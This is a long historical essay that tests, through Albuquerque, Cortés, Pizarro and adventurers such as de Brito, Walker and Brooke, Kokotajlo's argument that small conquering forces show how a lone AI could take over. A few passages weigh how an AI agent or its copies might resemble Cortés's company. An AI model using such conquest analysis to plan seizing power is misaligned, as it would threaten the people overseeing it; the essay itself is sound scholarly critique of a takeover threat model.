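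Most of the newly arrived captains refused to help at Goa because they wanted to load spices and make their profit. Mendes wanted to go on to Malacca. Albuquerque took the matter to a council of captains, who decided that Mendes must wait until April. According to the *Commentaries*, they decided this because an earlier expedition had failed at Malacca with five ships and 400 men, Mendes's force was too small, and they had news that 50 ships and 10,000 men had left Suez to attack the Portuguese. Albuquerque promised Mendes a larger force later if he helped at Goa first.

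*Commentaries of Afonso Dalboquerque* therefore lists Mendes and his three other captains in the second Goa fleet. On 25 November the Portuguese retook the city from a garrison of about 9,000. Albuquerque reported to the king that his men had killed 6,000 Muslim men and women there.

It is hard to say whether he could have done this without the new ships. According to the *Commentaries*, he had already decided to attack again when the ships arrived, but he was grateful to see them. Bijapur had just driven out a force of about the same size, and many of Albuquerque's men were sick. Nobody recorded how many of the men in the November attack had come that autumn.

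The evidence is clearer that he needed reinforcements to keep Goa. While he was away at Malacca in 1511, Bijapur's army besieged the city and occupied a fortress at Benastarim, on the same island. He got back to India in February 1512 but for months had too few soldiers to relieve Goa. After large reinforcements arrived from Portugal that autumn, he attacked Benastarim with 4,000 Portuguese, the largest force they had yet assembled in India, and its garrison surrendered.

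### Malacca, 1511

Early in 1511 Albuquerque heard again that a fleet was coming from Egypt, and told Mendes that he could not spare the ships he had promised. Mendes said he would go to Malacca with the ships he already had. A council of captains ruled that he should hand them over to Albuquerque, but he sailed anyway. Albuquerque forced him to turn back and hanged two of his pilots. The winds were wrong for an expedition to the Red Sea, so Albuquerque went to Malacca himself.

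Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque conquered Malacca "against the orders of a rival conquistador". That rival, Mendes, had the king's commission to conquer the city. Albuquerque therefore disobeyed the king about who should conquer it, but he still carried out a royal plan to make it Portuguese. Prestage thinks Albuquerque's treatment of Mendes probably contributed to his own recall four years later.

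Albuquerque had 800 Portuguese and 200 auxiliaries from the Malabar coast of India. In late July they captured the bridge that joined the two halves of Malacca, but left it at nightfall because they were too tired to fortify it. They retook it in August and held it, and after several days of fighting the last defenders fled. Prestage puts the city's population at 100,000 and its defenders at 30,000. Even if the true figures were much lower, the victory was remarkable, and Albuquerque needed no further ships from Portugal to complete it.

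Albuquerque's expedition east left the Portuguese dangerously weak elsewhere. The monsoon kept him from returning for months, and Goa nearly fell in the meantime. In 1512 he told the king that with more men he would not have had to send soldiers into action twice at Goa and twice at Malacca.

### What could he get in Asia?

In the comments on his 2020 talk, Kokotajlo pointed out that local forces helped Albuquerque in many of his fights and policed the ports he took. Timoja, for example, brought about 2,000 men to the first attack on Goa. But local troops made up only a fifth of Albuquerque's soldiers at Malacca and a little over a third of those he took to Aden in 1513. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, they made up about 99 per cent of the besieging army. Albuquerque's local troops could not have replaced his Portuguese soldiers, and those at Goa deserted when Bijapur's army returned.

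He had more success finding money and equipment. The king often sent too little of both, and Albuquerque complained that he was short even of nails. He had ships built, guns cast and muskets made in India. He routed the trade in Arabian and Persian horses through Goa so he could tax it. In 1513 the Raja of Cananor supplied ginger for the Portuguese ships on credit because their trading post had neither money nor goods to pay for it. By September 1515 Albuquerque expected Hormuz and Goa to pay for themselves and leave a surplus.

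He also tried to create a settled population that could provide soldiers. With the king's permission, he married hundreds of his men to local women and gave them dowries. Any sons would take a generation to grow up, so he needed men from Portugal for the rest of his time as governor.

### Why did the king replace him?

In February 1515 Albuquerque left Goa for his second campaign at Hormuz with 27 ships and 1,500 Portuguese, and this time he secured the city and resumed building the fort. The larger force was probably one reason, but conditions had also changed, so the comparison with the first campaign is rough. Khwaja Atar was dead, and the new king of Hormuz wanted to be free of Rais Hamid, the Persian who controlled him. Albuquerque's captains killed Rais Hamid at a meeting.

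Kokotajlo's statement that Albuquerque completed the plan by 1513 is wrong. Albuquerque tried to take Aden that year with 24 ships and 1,700 Europeans, but failed and never took it. The Portuguese did not securely hold Hormuz until 1515, and the Red Sea route remained open.

Meanwhile, Portuguese officials at Cochin had been writing to the king against him. They accused him of theft and immorality, and his enemies suggested that he wanted to become an independent ruler at Goa. The officials also wanted the king to give up Goa, partly because trade there cut into their profits at Cochin. The king ordered Albuquerque to ask his leading men for their written opinions. Albuquerque was furious, but he put the case for abandoning the city to a council, which voted to keep it. The king accepted the decision.

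Albuquerque's behaviour when the king replaced him in 1515 is weak evidence of his obedience, because he had little chance to resist. He was already dying when he learned at sea that Lopo Soares de Albergaria was the new governor. He wrote a last letter asking the king to reward his son, and died off Goa in December. The following March the king, who had not yet heard of his death, wrote telling him to stay on if he had taken Aden or if the Egyptian fleet had come.

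### Can he stand for a small actor without a state?

Albuquerque's career supports claims about what small forces can do, but not about what small actors can do without a state. The king was too far away to control Albuquerque's daily decisions, so Albuquerque chose targets and diverted ships himself. But a state had raised his forces, and he could keep making these decisions only while the king kept him in office and sent more men.

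So Kokotajlo should not have counted Albuquerque among his "non-state entities", even while conceding that he had extra support from home. A Portuguese adventurer who had left royal service would be a better test of what someone could do without a state.

Without Albuquerque, only Cortés and Pizarro remain as possible examples of conquest without state backing. Pizarro learned from Cortés, so the two cases are not independent. This weakens Kokotajlo's appeal to three separate successes for conquerors of this kind.

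## What held small Spanish companies together?

The members of a Spanish company already shared a language, a religion and a body of law when they met, and many also had relatives or neighbours in the ranks. Cortés and Pizarro could rely on this shared culture from the first day, and they did not need ships from Spain to maintain it. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* attributes the fall of the Inca empire to superior technology, local alliances, Old World diseases and an Inca civil war. To exploit any of these, a few hundred unpaid men had to keep obeying orders and trusting each other in a country where they could easily have split up.

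### The men at Cajamarca

The fullest evidence concerns the 168 men who captured Atahualpa. Pizarro's notary listed everyone who took a share of the ransom, and Lockhart reconstructed these men's lives in *The Men of Cajamarca* (1972). He found a home region for 131 of them, including 36 from Extremadura, the poor western region where Pizarro grew up, and 34 from Andalusia. Only two came from outside Spain, one of them the Greek gunner Pedro de Candia. Most were commoners from towns and ports, and a few were African or of Muslim descent, so membership did not depend on birth alone.

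*Financial History* applies Lockhart's figures on the occupations of 47 conquistadors to the founders of Panama, and adds that no such data exist for Pizarro's men in Peru. This looks like a mistake, because Lockhart's book is about Pizarro's men and has chapters on their clerks, men of affairs, artisans and seamen. The figures also don't fit Panama. More than half of Lockhart's 47 were merchants, managers, clerks or notaries, but Elliott (1984), in *The Cambridge History of Latin America*, cites a list of 93 men who held encomiendas in Panama in 1519, only ten of whom came from the middling and professional classes.

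If the 47 were at Cajamarca, the company included about a dozen clerks and notaries. Neither Pizarro nor Almagro could read, but the clerks and notaries enabled them to make contracts that a court in Spain would enforce. Juif and Baten compare education in Peru before the conquest with education in Europe and Asia, and suggest that their findings help explain how 168 men defeated an army of 80,000. If education did help, the company benefited from the schooling of a minority of its men.

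The men also had experience in common, though little of it came from European wars. According to Elliott, before Pizarro left Panama, tropical diseases killed many of the recruits he had brought from Spain. Most of the others had learned to fight in the Caribbean islands and Central America, and only one or two had been in Mexico. Pizarro may have copied Cortés's strategy, as Kokotajlo suggests, but his men's experience came from smaller raids. Pizarro himself had been in the Indies for about thirty years. *The Pizarro Family Enterprise in Sixteenth-Century Peru* places him among the lieutenants of an expedition in 1509 and with Vasco Núñez de Balboa when Balboa reached the Pacific in 1513.

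### What tied them to each other

The earliest Caribbean expeditions followed an Italian model, in which a few investors hired men for wages. *The Pizarro Family Enterprise in Sixteenth-Century Peru* explains that companies whose members took shares had replaced this model by the 1520s. This form, the *compaña*, went back to the medieval wars against the Muslim kingdoms of Spain. Normally only sailors still drew wages, so a captain could keep an army in the field for years without paying it, and a man who left early risked losing everything he had put in.

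Within the company, men formed smaller partnerships. Some pooled their money to buy a horse and stayed partners for years because they had agreed how to divide the proceeds. Debt tied others who had bought horses or equipment on credit, because investors took repayment out of their shares.

Pizarro and Almagro began as partners of this sort. They served together on an expedition in 1519, held an encomienda jointly in 1522 and pooled their property so thoroughly that nobody could tell who owned what. They may never have written their agreement down.

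Kinship strengthened the core of the company. Pizarro sailed from Spain in 1530 with four half-brothers, three of them sons of the father who had left him out of his will. He also had a group of men from Trujillo, his home town, and the places nearby. Lockhart found that Pizarro's friends and fellow townsmen tended to stay in Peru after receiving their gold, while his rivals tended to go home. Cortés, also from Extremadura, had a similar group around him. But regional loyalty could also divide Spaniards. When Narváez landed in Mexico, Bernal Díaz joked that the newcomers were Basques who talked like Otomí Indians.

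The common language helped the Spaniards keep their affairs private. In Mexico they depended on Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, and Maya. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that the Aztecs would have found it hard to turn Cortés's men against each other if every conversation had to go through her. This is plausible for the first months, when few people could translate.

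Fear and religion made desertion less attractive. Elliott points out that a Spaniard who left his companions risked dying alone at the hands of people he regarded as heathens. He adds that even men with bitter personal quarrels were "at one in being both Christians and Spaniards". The men also expected the king to reward them for fighting. In Mexico, the 607 who counted themselves as Cortés's first companions guarded their precedence over the 534 who had joined later. Both groups then united against everyone who came after the conquest, and in 1543 they got Charles V to declare them the first discoverers of New Spain.

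### Kokotajlo's 500 warriors

Weapons alone may not explain the Spanish conquests. In a thought experiment, Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training would have taken over Mexico without him. He allows that an exceptional commander might have made the difference, but thinks it unlikely that one small region produced several such commanders at once by chance.

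Cortés would not have had much equipment to hand over. By Elliott's count he had 13 muskets, 14 cannon and 16 horses, and most of his men carried only swords, pikes and knives. Restall thinks the steel sword mattered most, but *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education, argues that he underestimates the mounted lancer, against whom indigenous armies had no effective defence. A Mexican warrior could probably have learned to use a sword within weeks, but a good lancer needed much longer, as well as a horse that someone had bred and trained. So by assuming expert training, Kokotajlo already gives the 500 warriors part of what Spanish society had given Cortés's men.

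The experiment still suggests that belonging to a particular society was part of the advantage. If the 500 warriors had come from Tlaxcala, for example, they too would have been united by a shared language, shared gods and long experience of fighting side by side. They might have beaten Narváez in 1520, but because they were not Spaniards, they could hardly have persuaded his men to serve under them. The captains of the later supply ships would not have come ashore to greet them as friends either. So although they would have started with the same weapons as Cortés, they would have had no good way to replace their losses.

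The experiment cannot show how large this part of the advantage was, because it removes both experience of conquest and membership of Spanish society. Narváez's defeat helps separate the two. His men had the same language, law and religion as Cortés's company, similar weapons and about twice the numbers, and Cortés beat them in one night. Garay's colonists were also Spaniards, and the people of Pánuco drove them out. Spanish culture and equipment were therefore not enough without good leadership, which supports Kokotajlo's emphasis on cunning.

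Something like the experiment happened unplanned in Chile. The Araucanians, who had no central ruler, destroyed a Spanish force at Tucapel in 1553 and killed its commander, Pedro de Valdivia. Elliott writes that by the end of the 1560s they had become horsemen and had begun to master the arquebus, an early musket. From 1603 the Crown had to keep a standing army of about 2,000 men against them. So local people with Spanish weapons could stop a conquest. It is harder to say whether they could have carried one out, since the Araucanians were defending their own country.

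### Plots in Cortés's camp

Cortés could not take his company's loyalty for granted. In 1519 he hanged two of Velázquez's friends for planning to seize a boat, and he also had a pilot mutilated and several sailors flogged. According to Bernal Díaz, he sighed as he signed the death sentences and wished he did not know how to write. The new town council had elected him chief justice, and he punished the plotters under that authority, which they disputed.

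After the flight from Tenochtitlan in 1520, many of Narváez's former men wanted to march to the coast and sail home. Bernal Díaz recalled that they presented Cortés with a formal demand before a royal notary instead of simply deserting. Cortés refused, but later allowed some of them to leave for Cuba.

The most dangerous plot came in the spring of 1521, shortly before the siege. Antonio de Villafaña, a friend of Velázquez who had arrived with Narváez, planned to have Cortés stabbed at table while he read a letter supposedly from his father. Someone warned Cortés, who arrested Villafaña, found a list of his associates and hanged him. Cortés then spread the story that Villafaña had swallowed the list, because he could not spare so many men and preferred them to think he had not seen their names. From then on he kept a bodyguard.

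The plotters wanted to kill Cortés and stay in the war. Bernal Díaz wrote that they had already chosen a new chief constable, magistrates, councillors and a treasurer from among themselves. As captain general they had picked Velázquez's brother-in-law, Francisco Verdugo, who knew nothing of the plan. They meant to replace Cortés with another Spaniard under the same institutions. If they had succeeded, the company would still have had common rules, but it might well have fallen apart because few other captains could have managed its allies so well.

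### The war between the Pizarros and Almagro

Unlike Cortés, Pizarro could not prevent a serious split. His quarrel with Almagro over the contract with the Crown grew worse when the company divided the treasure at Cajamarca. Pizarro took 57,220 pesos of gold and his brother Hernando 31,080. Almagro's men, who had arrived after the capture, received 20,000 pesos between them to help with their debts. That came to little more than 100 pesos each, while an ordinary foot soldier in Pizarro's company received about 4,400.

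In June 1535 Pizarro and Almagro swore during mass to remain partners, and called down damnation on whichever of them broke the oath. In April 1537 Almagro seized Cuzco from the Pizarros, claiming that it lay inside the territory the king had granted him. Both men accepted a friar as arbitrator, but when he decided for Pizarro, Almagro's side rejected the decision.

Hernando Pizarro, whom Almagro had imprisoned and then released, raised an army. Before the battle he told his foot soldiers that good men should be judged by their courage, not their horses, and promised them fair rewards. He defeated Almagro at Las Salinas, near Cuzco, in April 1538. Perhaps 150 Spaniards died, nearly as many as had captured Atahualpa. Hernando put Almagro on trial, refused to let him appeal to the king and had him executed in July. In June 1541, some of Almagro's impoverished followers broke into Francisco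 Pizarro's house in Lima and murdered him.

Men who shared a country, a religion and even a business partnership killed each other over land and gold. A sceptic could take this as proof that shared culture did very little. One reply is that both sides still appealed to the same king and law, and that revolts against the Crown itself came later. Almagro and the Pizarros disputed where a royal boundary ran. After murdering Francisco Pizarro, the killers shouted "Long live the king!" and had the town council of Lima recognise Almagro's son as governor.

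The reply is right about what they were fighting over, but it does not show that the ties were strong. Neither the king's decrees nor an oath at mass prevented the war. A shared law and language let a beaten man join the winning side, but he also needed a reason to join. Cortés promised Narváez's men a share of Mexico. The Pizarros gave nothing to most of Almagro's defeated men, who lived in poverty among the victors until some of them took revenge.

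Kokotajlo asks why the conquistadors were able to divide the local people rather than being divided by them, and suggests that the Spaniards were probably "united in the ways that mattered". Local rulers did try to exploit Spanish divisions. According to Bernal Díaz, Moctezuma secretly sent gold and food to Narváez, who promised to free him. This failed because Cortés defeated Narváez and the two Spanish armies merged. Elliott thinks dissension among the Spaniards in Peru encouraged Manco Inca to rebel, and that their civil war is a large part of why the conquest remained unfinished. Manco also negotiated with Almagro in 1537, but they did not become allies. He later sheltered several of Almagro's defeated followers, who murdered him, apparently because they hoped for a royal pardon and thought the Crown could give them more than he could.

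### Was Cortés a single actor?

Several hundred Spaniards and a great many allies conquered Mexico under Cortés's leadership. Kokotajlo asks whether an AI system could be as cunning relative to its enemies as Cortés was to his, but the victory also required people who could sail a brigantine, repair a crossbow or hold a causeway. During the siege, Cortés divided his land forces among three captains, Pedro de Alvarado, Cristóbal de Olid and Gonzalo de Sandoval, who were camped several miles apart and knew what to do without constantly consulting him.

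A lone AI agent, running as a single copy, would therefore differ from Cortés even if Spain had never sent him a ship. It would have no conspirator like Villafaña to fear and no shares to divide, but it would also have no captains, and nobody in its own camp could take over if it failed. To resemble Cortés's company, it would have to recruit people or run more copies of itself, and whether those copies would hold together is a separate question.

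Jerónimo de Aguilar is a closer match for a lone AI agent. A shipwreck left him and a small group of other Spaniards in Yucatán in 1511, and he lived there until Cortés arrived in 1519. He had the same language, faith and upbringing as the men who later took Tenochtitlan, but he had no company around him and spent most of those eight years as a slave.

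## How did conquerors fare without a state behind them?

If the conquistadors needed home backing, people who tried similar things without it should usually have failed. Five adventurers offer a rough test. Gonzalo Pizarro and Lope de Aguirre were Spaniards in the Americas who turned against the Crown. Filipe de Brito in Burma, William Walker in Nicaragua and James Brooke in Borneo had little or no support from a government at home when they started. All five seized a town or a territory, but only Brooke kept what he had seized.

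These five men matter only as a test of premise 2, the claim that home backing was necessary. They are not part of Kokotajlo's argument about AI.

### Gonzalo Pizarro in Peru, 1544 to 1548

Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's half-brother, governed Peru for more than three years against the king's wishes. In 1542 Charles V issued the New Laws, which restricted encomiendas, the grants that the conquerors of Peru lived on. The first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, arrived in 1544 to enforce them. Escudero Villanueva (2020) recounts in *El ocaso de los conquistadores* that the encomenderos, who held these grants, tried to bargain with the viceroy, and several town councils then asked Gonzalo to lead the opposition as governor. The viceroy spent more than 80,000 pesos of royal money on an army, according to *Viceroy Blasco Núñez Vela, encomenderos and expenses for the pacification of Peru*, but had to flee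 to Quito. In 1546 Gonzalo's men defeated and killed him at Iñaquito.

Gonzalo now had far more resources than Cortés or Francisco Pizarro had started with. His lieutenants in ten towns collected tribute, raised soldiers and moved encomiendas from his enemies to his friends. Gonzalo also drew on the royal treasury and had a fleet, which plundered Panama and briefly held it. One ally in Cuzco had indigenous craftsmen making weapons, though by early 1547 he was apologising that he could not deliver all he had promised.

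Of the four kinds of home backing, Gonzalo therefore mainly lacked legitimacy. He could feed and pay his army from Peru's resources and fill its ranks with Spanish settlers there, who didn't have to learn a new language or law. He sought the king's approval afterwards, as Cortés had done before the king pardoned him for rebelling. Prescott describes a letter in which the inhabitants of Lima told a new royal envoy that he had come too late. They said they were sending an embassy to ask the king to confirm what they had done, and that they needed no pardon because they had committed no crime. Gonzalo also wrote to the king to defend his government. But he had overthrown a viceroy to stop the king's laws in a country the king already held, whereas Cortés had quarrelled with a governor and brought the king a new country.

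The envoy was a priest, Pedro de la Gasca. The Crown had sent him in 1546 with authority to pardon rebels and news that it would undo the harm the New Laws had caused the settlers. Rebels who deserted Gonzalo could now expect to be safe, and they had lost much of their original reason to revolt. In Panama, Gonzalo's fleet commander, Pedro de Hinojosa, changed sides and handed over the ships. Lorenzo de Aldana, one of the men carrying the letter from Lima, also changed sides there. La Gasca then used the fleet to carry his troops to Peru.

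Gonzalo's forces still beat a royalist army at Huarina in October 1547. But when he met La Gasca at Jaquijahuana, near Cuzco, on 9 April 1548, most of his army deserted while he watched, according to the encyclopaedia article *Pizarro, Gonzalo (c. 1506–1548)*. The royalists executed him the next day, along with his field commander, Francisco de Carvajal, and 48 other leaders.

Historians disagree about why so many men left Gonzalo Pizarro. One older explanation is that they respected the monarchy too much to fight it. Escudero Villanueva puts more weight on their property. War and disease were killing the indigenous people whose work supported the encomiendas. One lieutenant in Charcas, the richest region, saw his tributaries fall from 1,200 to 500. An expedition took about 700 people from Gonzalo's own encomienda, and reportedly none returned. In Arequipa, settlers arrested Gonzalo's lieutenant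 after his side took away their weapons. The new silver mines at Potosí also gave settlers in Charcas a way to get rich without any governor's favours, as long as there was peace. They killed Gonzalo's lieutenant there, who kept demanding tribute for the war, and supported a royalist captain.

The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits the older one, because La Gasca's offer reached Peru in the same period. Poverty explains why a settler would stop supporting Gonzalo, but it less clearly explains why he would join the king, whose army was also expensive to feed. Gerónimo de Aliaga, an encomendero who joined La Gasca, claimed that the royalists ate more than 70,000 of his livestock and left him ruined. La Gasca could offer peace, and land grants that nobody could later cancel as the gifts of a rebel. Settlers who wanted to keep their property therefore had a reason to care about legitimacy,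 even if they felt no particular love for the king.

Carvajal had urged Gonzalo to make himself king of Peru, marry an Inca princess, create nobles and grant encomiendas in perpetuity. As king, he could have claimed the authority to grant titles himself. He hesitated, so nobody knows whether the settlers would have accepted those titles.

### Lope de Aguirre's rebellion of 1561

Aguirre went further and renounced the king. In September 1560, about 300 Spaniards and several hundred indigenous people set out from Peru in three brigantines to look for El Dorado, according to El Pensador. On 1 January 1561, Aguirre and other conspirators killed the commander, Pedro de Ursúa, and proclaimed a young officer, Fernando de Guzmán, as their prince. Guzmán was dead within months, and Aguirre led the survivors down the Amazon to the Atlantic. According to *Lope de Aguirre* (2016), they landed on the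 island of Margarita, off Venezuela, in July and then crossed to the mainland.

Lope de Aguirre wrote to Philip II, Charles's son, from Venezuela. In *Letter from Lope de Aguirre, rebel, to King Philip of Spain, 1561*, he still introduced himself as the king's "lesser vassal" and listed his 24 years of service in Peru. Díez Torres, in *Los marañones y la polémica de la conquista*, finds legal and theological ideas about who had a right to the Americas beneath the letter's mocking tone, and disputes the portrayal of Aguirre as a madman by writers of his time.

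Aguirre's case did not hold his company together. At Barquisimeto, in late October, groups of his men marched out as though to attack the king's troops, then shouted "Long live the king" and joined them. They told the royalists that the men still inside would not fight either. Aguirre died on 27 October, about ten months after the murder of Ursúa, and nobody had sent him men or supplies in that time.

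Aguirre's failure fits premise 2 but is weak evidence for it. He had come to power by killing his commander, and his followers had good reason to fear that he would kill them too. They might have left him even if the king had approved of him. Gonzalo Pizarro is better evidence because he had strong support at first and lost it.

### Filipe de Brito at Syriam, about 1599 to 1613

Unlike Albuquerque, the Portuguese adventurer de Brito worked outside his own king's service, so his case tests how a conqueror fared without his home state behind him. According to Lost Footsteps' *The end of Filipe de Brito*, he was born poor in Lisbon and became a mercenary for the king of Arakan, a kingdom on the western coast of present-day Myanmar. The king gave him an estate in Bengal, which made him rich. In 1599 Arakan helped bring down the Burmese empire based at Pegu. Leider (2002) explains that the king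 wanted to revive trade in a country ruined by war and chose to keep only its most important port, Syriam. The king left de Brito in control of it.

A state other than his own therefore put de Brito in Syriam. *Arakan and Bengal* (van Galen, 2008) describes a small garrison of Arakanese and Portuguese soldiers with orders to build a fort. When de Brito went back to Bengal in late 1600, he secretly told his captains to take control of the surrounding area. They defeated the ruler of the inland city of Prome, killed a local lord in a night attack, and survived several sieges over the next two years.

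In 1602 de Brito travelled to Goa, the seat of Portuguese government in Asia, to ask for support. The viceroy agreed to provide a fleet, men and supplies, and gave him authority over all the Portuguese in Bengal and Burma. De Brito also became a nobleman of the royal household and married the viceroy's niece. In return the Crown was to have a customs house at Syriam, but it never sent any significant sum to Goa. In 1591 an earlier king had refused to support Portuguese settlers in Bengal because forts there would cost too much to defend. His successor was more receptive, and de Brito now had a port to offer.

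The king of Arakan soon regretted his choice. In 1605 his son attacked Syriam, but the fleet got stuck in a channel with no outlet to the sea and most of the army changed sides. De Brito apparently captured the prince and released him on condition that the king address de Brito as an equal. In 1607 the king besieged Syriam with an army that de Brito put at 30,000, including 8,000 men with firearms. Van Galen considers de Brito's report of the siege more sober than other Portuguese accounts, though de Brito still had reason to flatter himself. The ruler of Prome, now allied with de Brito, sent food, soldiers and equipment. The siege lasted about six weeks, until the monsoon arrived. Portuguese soldiers fought on both sides, and van Galen's account mentions no relief from Goa.

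De Brito later allied himself with Banha Dala, the lord of the nearby port of Martaban, and the two men probably arranged a marriage between their children. By 1612 Dutch merchants in Siam were reporting fears that he would soon be too strong for any neighbouring kingdom to stop. But in 1613 Banha Dala went over to Anaukpetlun, the king of Ava, who was besieging Syriam. The fort fell in April, and Anaukpetlun had de Brito impaled. Three ships from Arakan, which by then preferred him to the king of Ava, came to relieve him but arrived too late.

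De Brito had held the port for about thirteen years. Goa's support gave him rank, and probably some ships and men, but local allies seem to have mattered more when he was in most danger. It also helped him that war had broken the country into small rival territories, and once Ava was strong enough to reunite them, he could not hold out alone. Of the five cases, his best supports the view that an adventurer could last with weak support from home, although he never lasted long without support from somebody.

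### William Walker in Nicaragua, 1855 to 1857

William Walker, an American hired by the Liberal side in Nicaragua's civil war, sailed from San Francisco on 4 May 1855 with 57 followers. In October a peace treaty made him commander-in-chief, and in 1856 he declared himself president. According to EBSCO's *William Walker Invades Nicaragua*, the United States recognised him, and he legalised slavery and made English the official language.

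Walker needed a steady flow of American recruits, and most of them travelled on the route of the Accessory Transit Company, which carried tens of thousands of passengers a year. Before a railway crossed the United States, many travellers between the east coast and California went through Nicaragua. They landed at Greytown on the Atlantic side, took the company's riverboats up the San Juan River and across Lake Nicaragua, and rode twelve miles by carriage to the Pacific. One schooner from New Orleans brought about 150 of Walker's volunteers to Greytown, and the company's small steamers took them inland.

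Cornelius Vanderbilt, the shipping magnate who had founded the company, was then fighting rivals for control of it. Walker sided with the rivals, and his government revoked the company's charter. This made Walker a target for Vanderbilt, Joseph Stout writes in a biography excerpted on the history website House Divided. In the autumn of 1856 Vanderbilt sent two agents to Costa Rica, which was at war with Walker. They proposed seizing the river steamers to stop men and munitions from reaching Walker from the Atlantic ports, and the Costa Rican president promised troops.

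The plan worked within weeks. In his memoir, Latin American Studies' *The Walker Expedition*, a recruit who reached Greytown early in January 1857 recalled that Walker had woken one morning to find himself cut off from the United States, his base of supplies. His enemies held the steamers and three fortified points on the river. Recruits could still land on the Pacific side, but had to fight their way to his camp at Rivas. A news dispatch of 4 April, House Divided's *Later from Nicaragua*, reported that 80 men from California had met Costa Rican troops on the way and lost 40. On 1 May Walker surrendered to the US Navy.

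Stout thinks Walker became easy to defeat once he lost his supply routes. That seems right, since he had no other large source of soldiers, but he had also betrayed the Liberals who hired him and given the neighbouring governments a reason to unite against him. Even with the river open, he would have had few local allies against a coalition of Central American armies. The case is stronger evidence that he needed reinforcements than that they would have saved him.

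Walker's case also shows that reinforcements did not have to come from a state, since a private company could move recruits for him as well as a navy could. He lost that help because he made an enemy of the man who had the money and agents to take the company back.

### James Brooke in Sarawak, from 1841

Brooke had served in the East India Company's army and came to Borneo in his own armed ship, the *Royalist*. *Raja James Brooke and Sarawak* (1972) describes Sarawak then as little more than the village of Kuching and its river, at the southern end of the sultanate of Brunei. Local Malay chiefs had rebelled against a governor who was extorting money from them, and a Brunei prince named Hassim was struggling to suppress the revolt. Brooke carried a letter to the sultan from the British governor at Singapore. He had no commission to take territory, but the letter may have made him look better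 connected than he was.

Hassim promised Brooke the governorship in return for help against the rebels, then delayed. According to the history website The British Empire, Brooke got his title on 24 September 1841 with the *Royalist*'s guns aimed at Hassim's palace. He wrote in his journal that he had "the great majority of all classes with me". That was his own judgement, but the rebel chiefs at least had a reason to prefer him, because he had persuaded Hassim to spare their lives. The sultan confirmed the appointment in 1842, and in exchange Brooke agreed to pay an annual tribute and respect the country's laws and religions. He therefore had a recognised local title before Britain gave him any office.

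The Royal Navy began to help Brooke in 1843. In May a party from HMS *Dido*, under Henry Keppel, joined Brooke's boat and a fleet of warriors from the Dayak, one of Borneo's indigenous peoples, to storm the forts of raiders on the Saribas river. The navy had its own reasons to take part, since piracy harmed British trade and, as The Gazette notes, the crews were keen to win prize money. That October the navy also helped Brooke install Hassim in Brunei as the sultan's chief minister. When hostile nobles later had Hassim murdered, a British squadron helped Brooke take Brunei, according to Akarinohon's *James Brooke*.

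The British government later made Brooke its consul-general in Borneo and governor of the island of Labuan in 1847, according to Epsilon's *James Brooke (1803–68)*. He received a knighthood the next year. His family ruled Sarawak for about a century before it became a British colony.

Brooke had held Sarawak for about twenty months before the *Dido*'s expedition, so he did not need the navy to take it. He might have kept it without the navy, but at much greater risk. The most obvious threats were the raiders on the coast and the hostile faction in Brunei, and British warships attacked both. If the sultan had changed his mind, Brooke's tribute and local support would not have protected him from either.

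### Seizing power and keeping it

| Leader and place | Force | What he took | How long he held it | What came from outside | What ended or saved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalo Pizarro, Peru | Spanish settlers already in Peru, with a fleet | the government of Peru, and Panama briefly | 1544 to 1548 | little, since Peru supplied him | his men accepted royal pardons and deserted |
| Lope de Aguirre, Venezuela | survivors of about 300 Spaniards | the island of Margarita | some weeks in 1561 | nothing | his men joined the king's troops |
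| Filipe de Brito, Burma | a small Portuguese and Arakanese garrison | the port of Syriam | about 13 years | his first post from Arakan, a title and promised forces from Goa, soldiers and food from Prome | a local ally changed sides and Ava took the fort |
| William Walker, Nicaragua | 57 followers at first | the government of Nicaragua | about 18 months | American recruits and supplies | his enemies captured the transit route and he surrendered to the US Navy |
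| James Brooke, Sarawak | one armed ship, with local supporters | Kuching and its river | his lifetime, then his heirs' | the Royal Navy from 1843, then British offices | a local title and naval help saved it |

None of these men needed troops from his home government to seize power. Most of them found a country already divided. Nicaragua was in a civil war, Sarawak was in revolt, Lower Burma had no effective ruler, and the Spanish settlers in Peru were furious with their viceroy. Walker and Brooke started with fewer men than Francisco Pizarro had at Cajamarca. These cases support Kokotajlo's view that a small force can take advantage of disorder, and they are consistent with the capture of Moctezuma in 1519.

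Keeping power was much harder. Brooke, who received the most help from his own government, lasted longest, and de Brito, who received some, came second. But this help may have been more a result of their success than a cause of it, since governments tended to help men who were already succeeding. The viceroy at Goa made his agreement with de Brito after de Brito had taken a port, and British captains joined Brooke after he had a base on the coast. Still, both men worked hard to get this support, so they evidently thought local success was not enough.

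Gonzalo Pizarro and Aguirre differ from the others because their own king was trying to remove them. An adventurer without a state's support can at least hope that his followers have nowhere better to go. Gonzalo's men could go to La Gasca, who spoke their language, led an army and could pardon them. Gonzalo's fall therefore shows how dangerous a rival claim to legitimacy was when followers already accepted it. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened to a man whose followers recognised no higher authority.

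It also matters whether the conqueror alone lost the country or his compatriots lost it too. Kokotajlo's standard is only whether the losers could still throw the invaders out. By that standard, Gonzalo's defeat did not reverse the conquest of Peru, because other Spaniards replaced him and the Incas got nothing back. But De Brito and Walker lost to armies from the region, and no compatriots took over what they had held.

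Premise 2 is therefore better supported for keeping power than for seizing it. In these cases an adventurer without a state could take a capital or a port, but he was likely to lose it within a few years unless a recognised authority supported him or others kept sending him men. De Brito lasted thirteen years, which shows that foreign and local rulers could provide part of this support.

### Few cases, and failures without a record

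Five cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when they come from three centuries and such different circumstances. They were also chosen because they bear on premise 2. A different selection of mercenaries and pirates might include more men who held on without help, or more who lost everything at once.

The larger problem is that historians mostly know about adventurers who had some success. A man whose followers deserted on the first day, or whose ship sank before he reached a port, rarely left letters to a king. Adventurers therefore seem, from the record, to have succeeded at seizing power more often than they did.

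Aleixo Garcia was a Portuguese sailor who survived a shipwreck off southern Brazil after an expedition of 1516. According to Country Studies, he learned Guaraní, the language of the local people, and spent almost eight years gathering men and supplies to raid a rich "White King" in the west. He left the coast in about 1524 with only a few Europeans. Kris Yotam Wiki's *Aleixo Garcia's expedition to the Inca Empire* puts his Guaraní army at about 2,000, a figure that is hard to check. They raided the edge of Inca territory and took silver several years before Francisco Pizarro reached Cajamarca.

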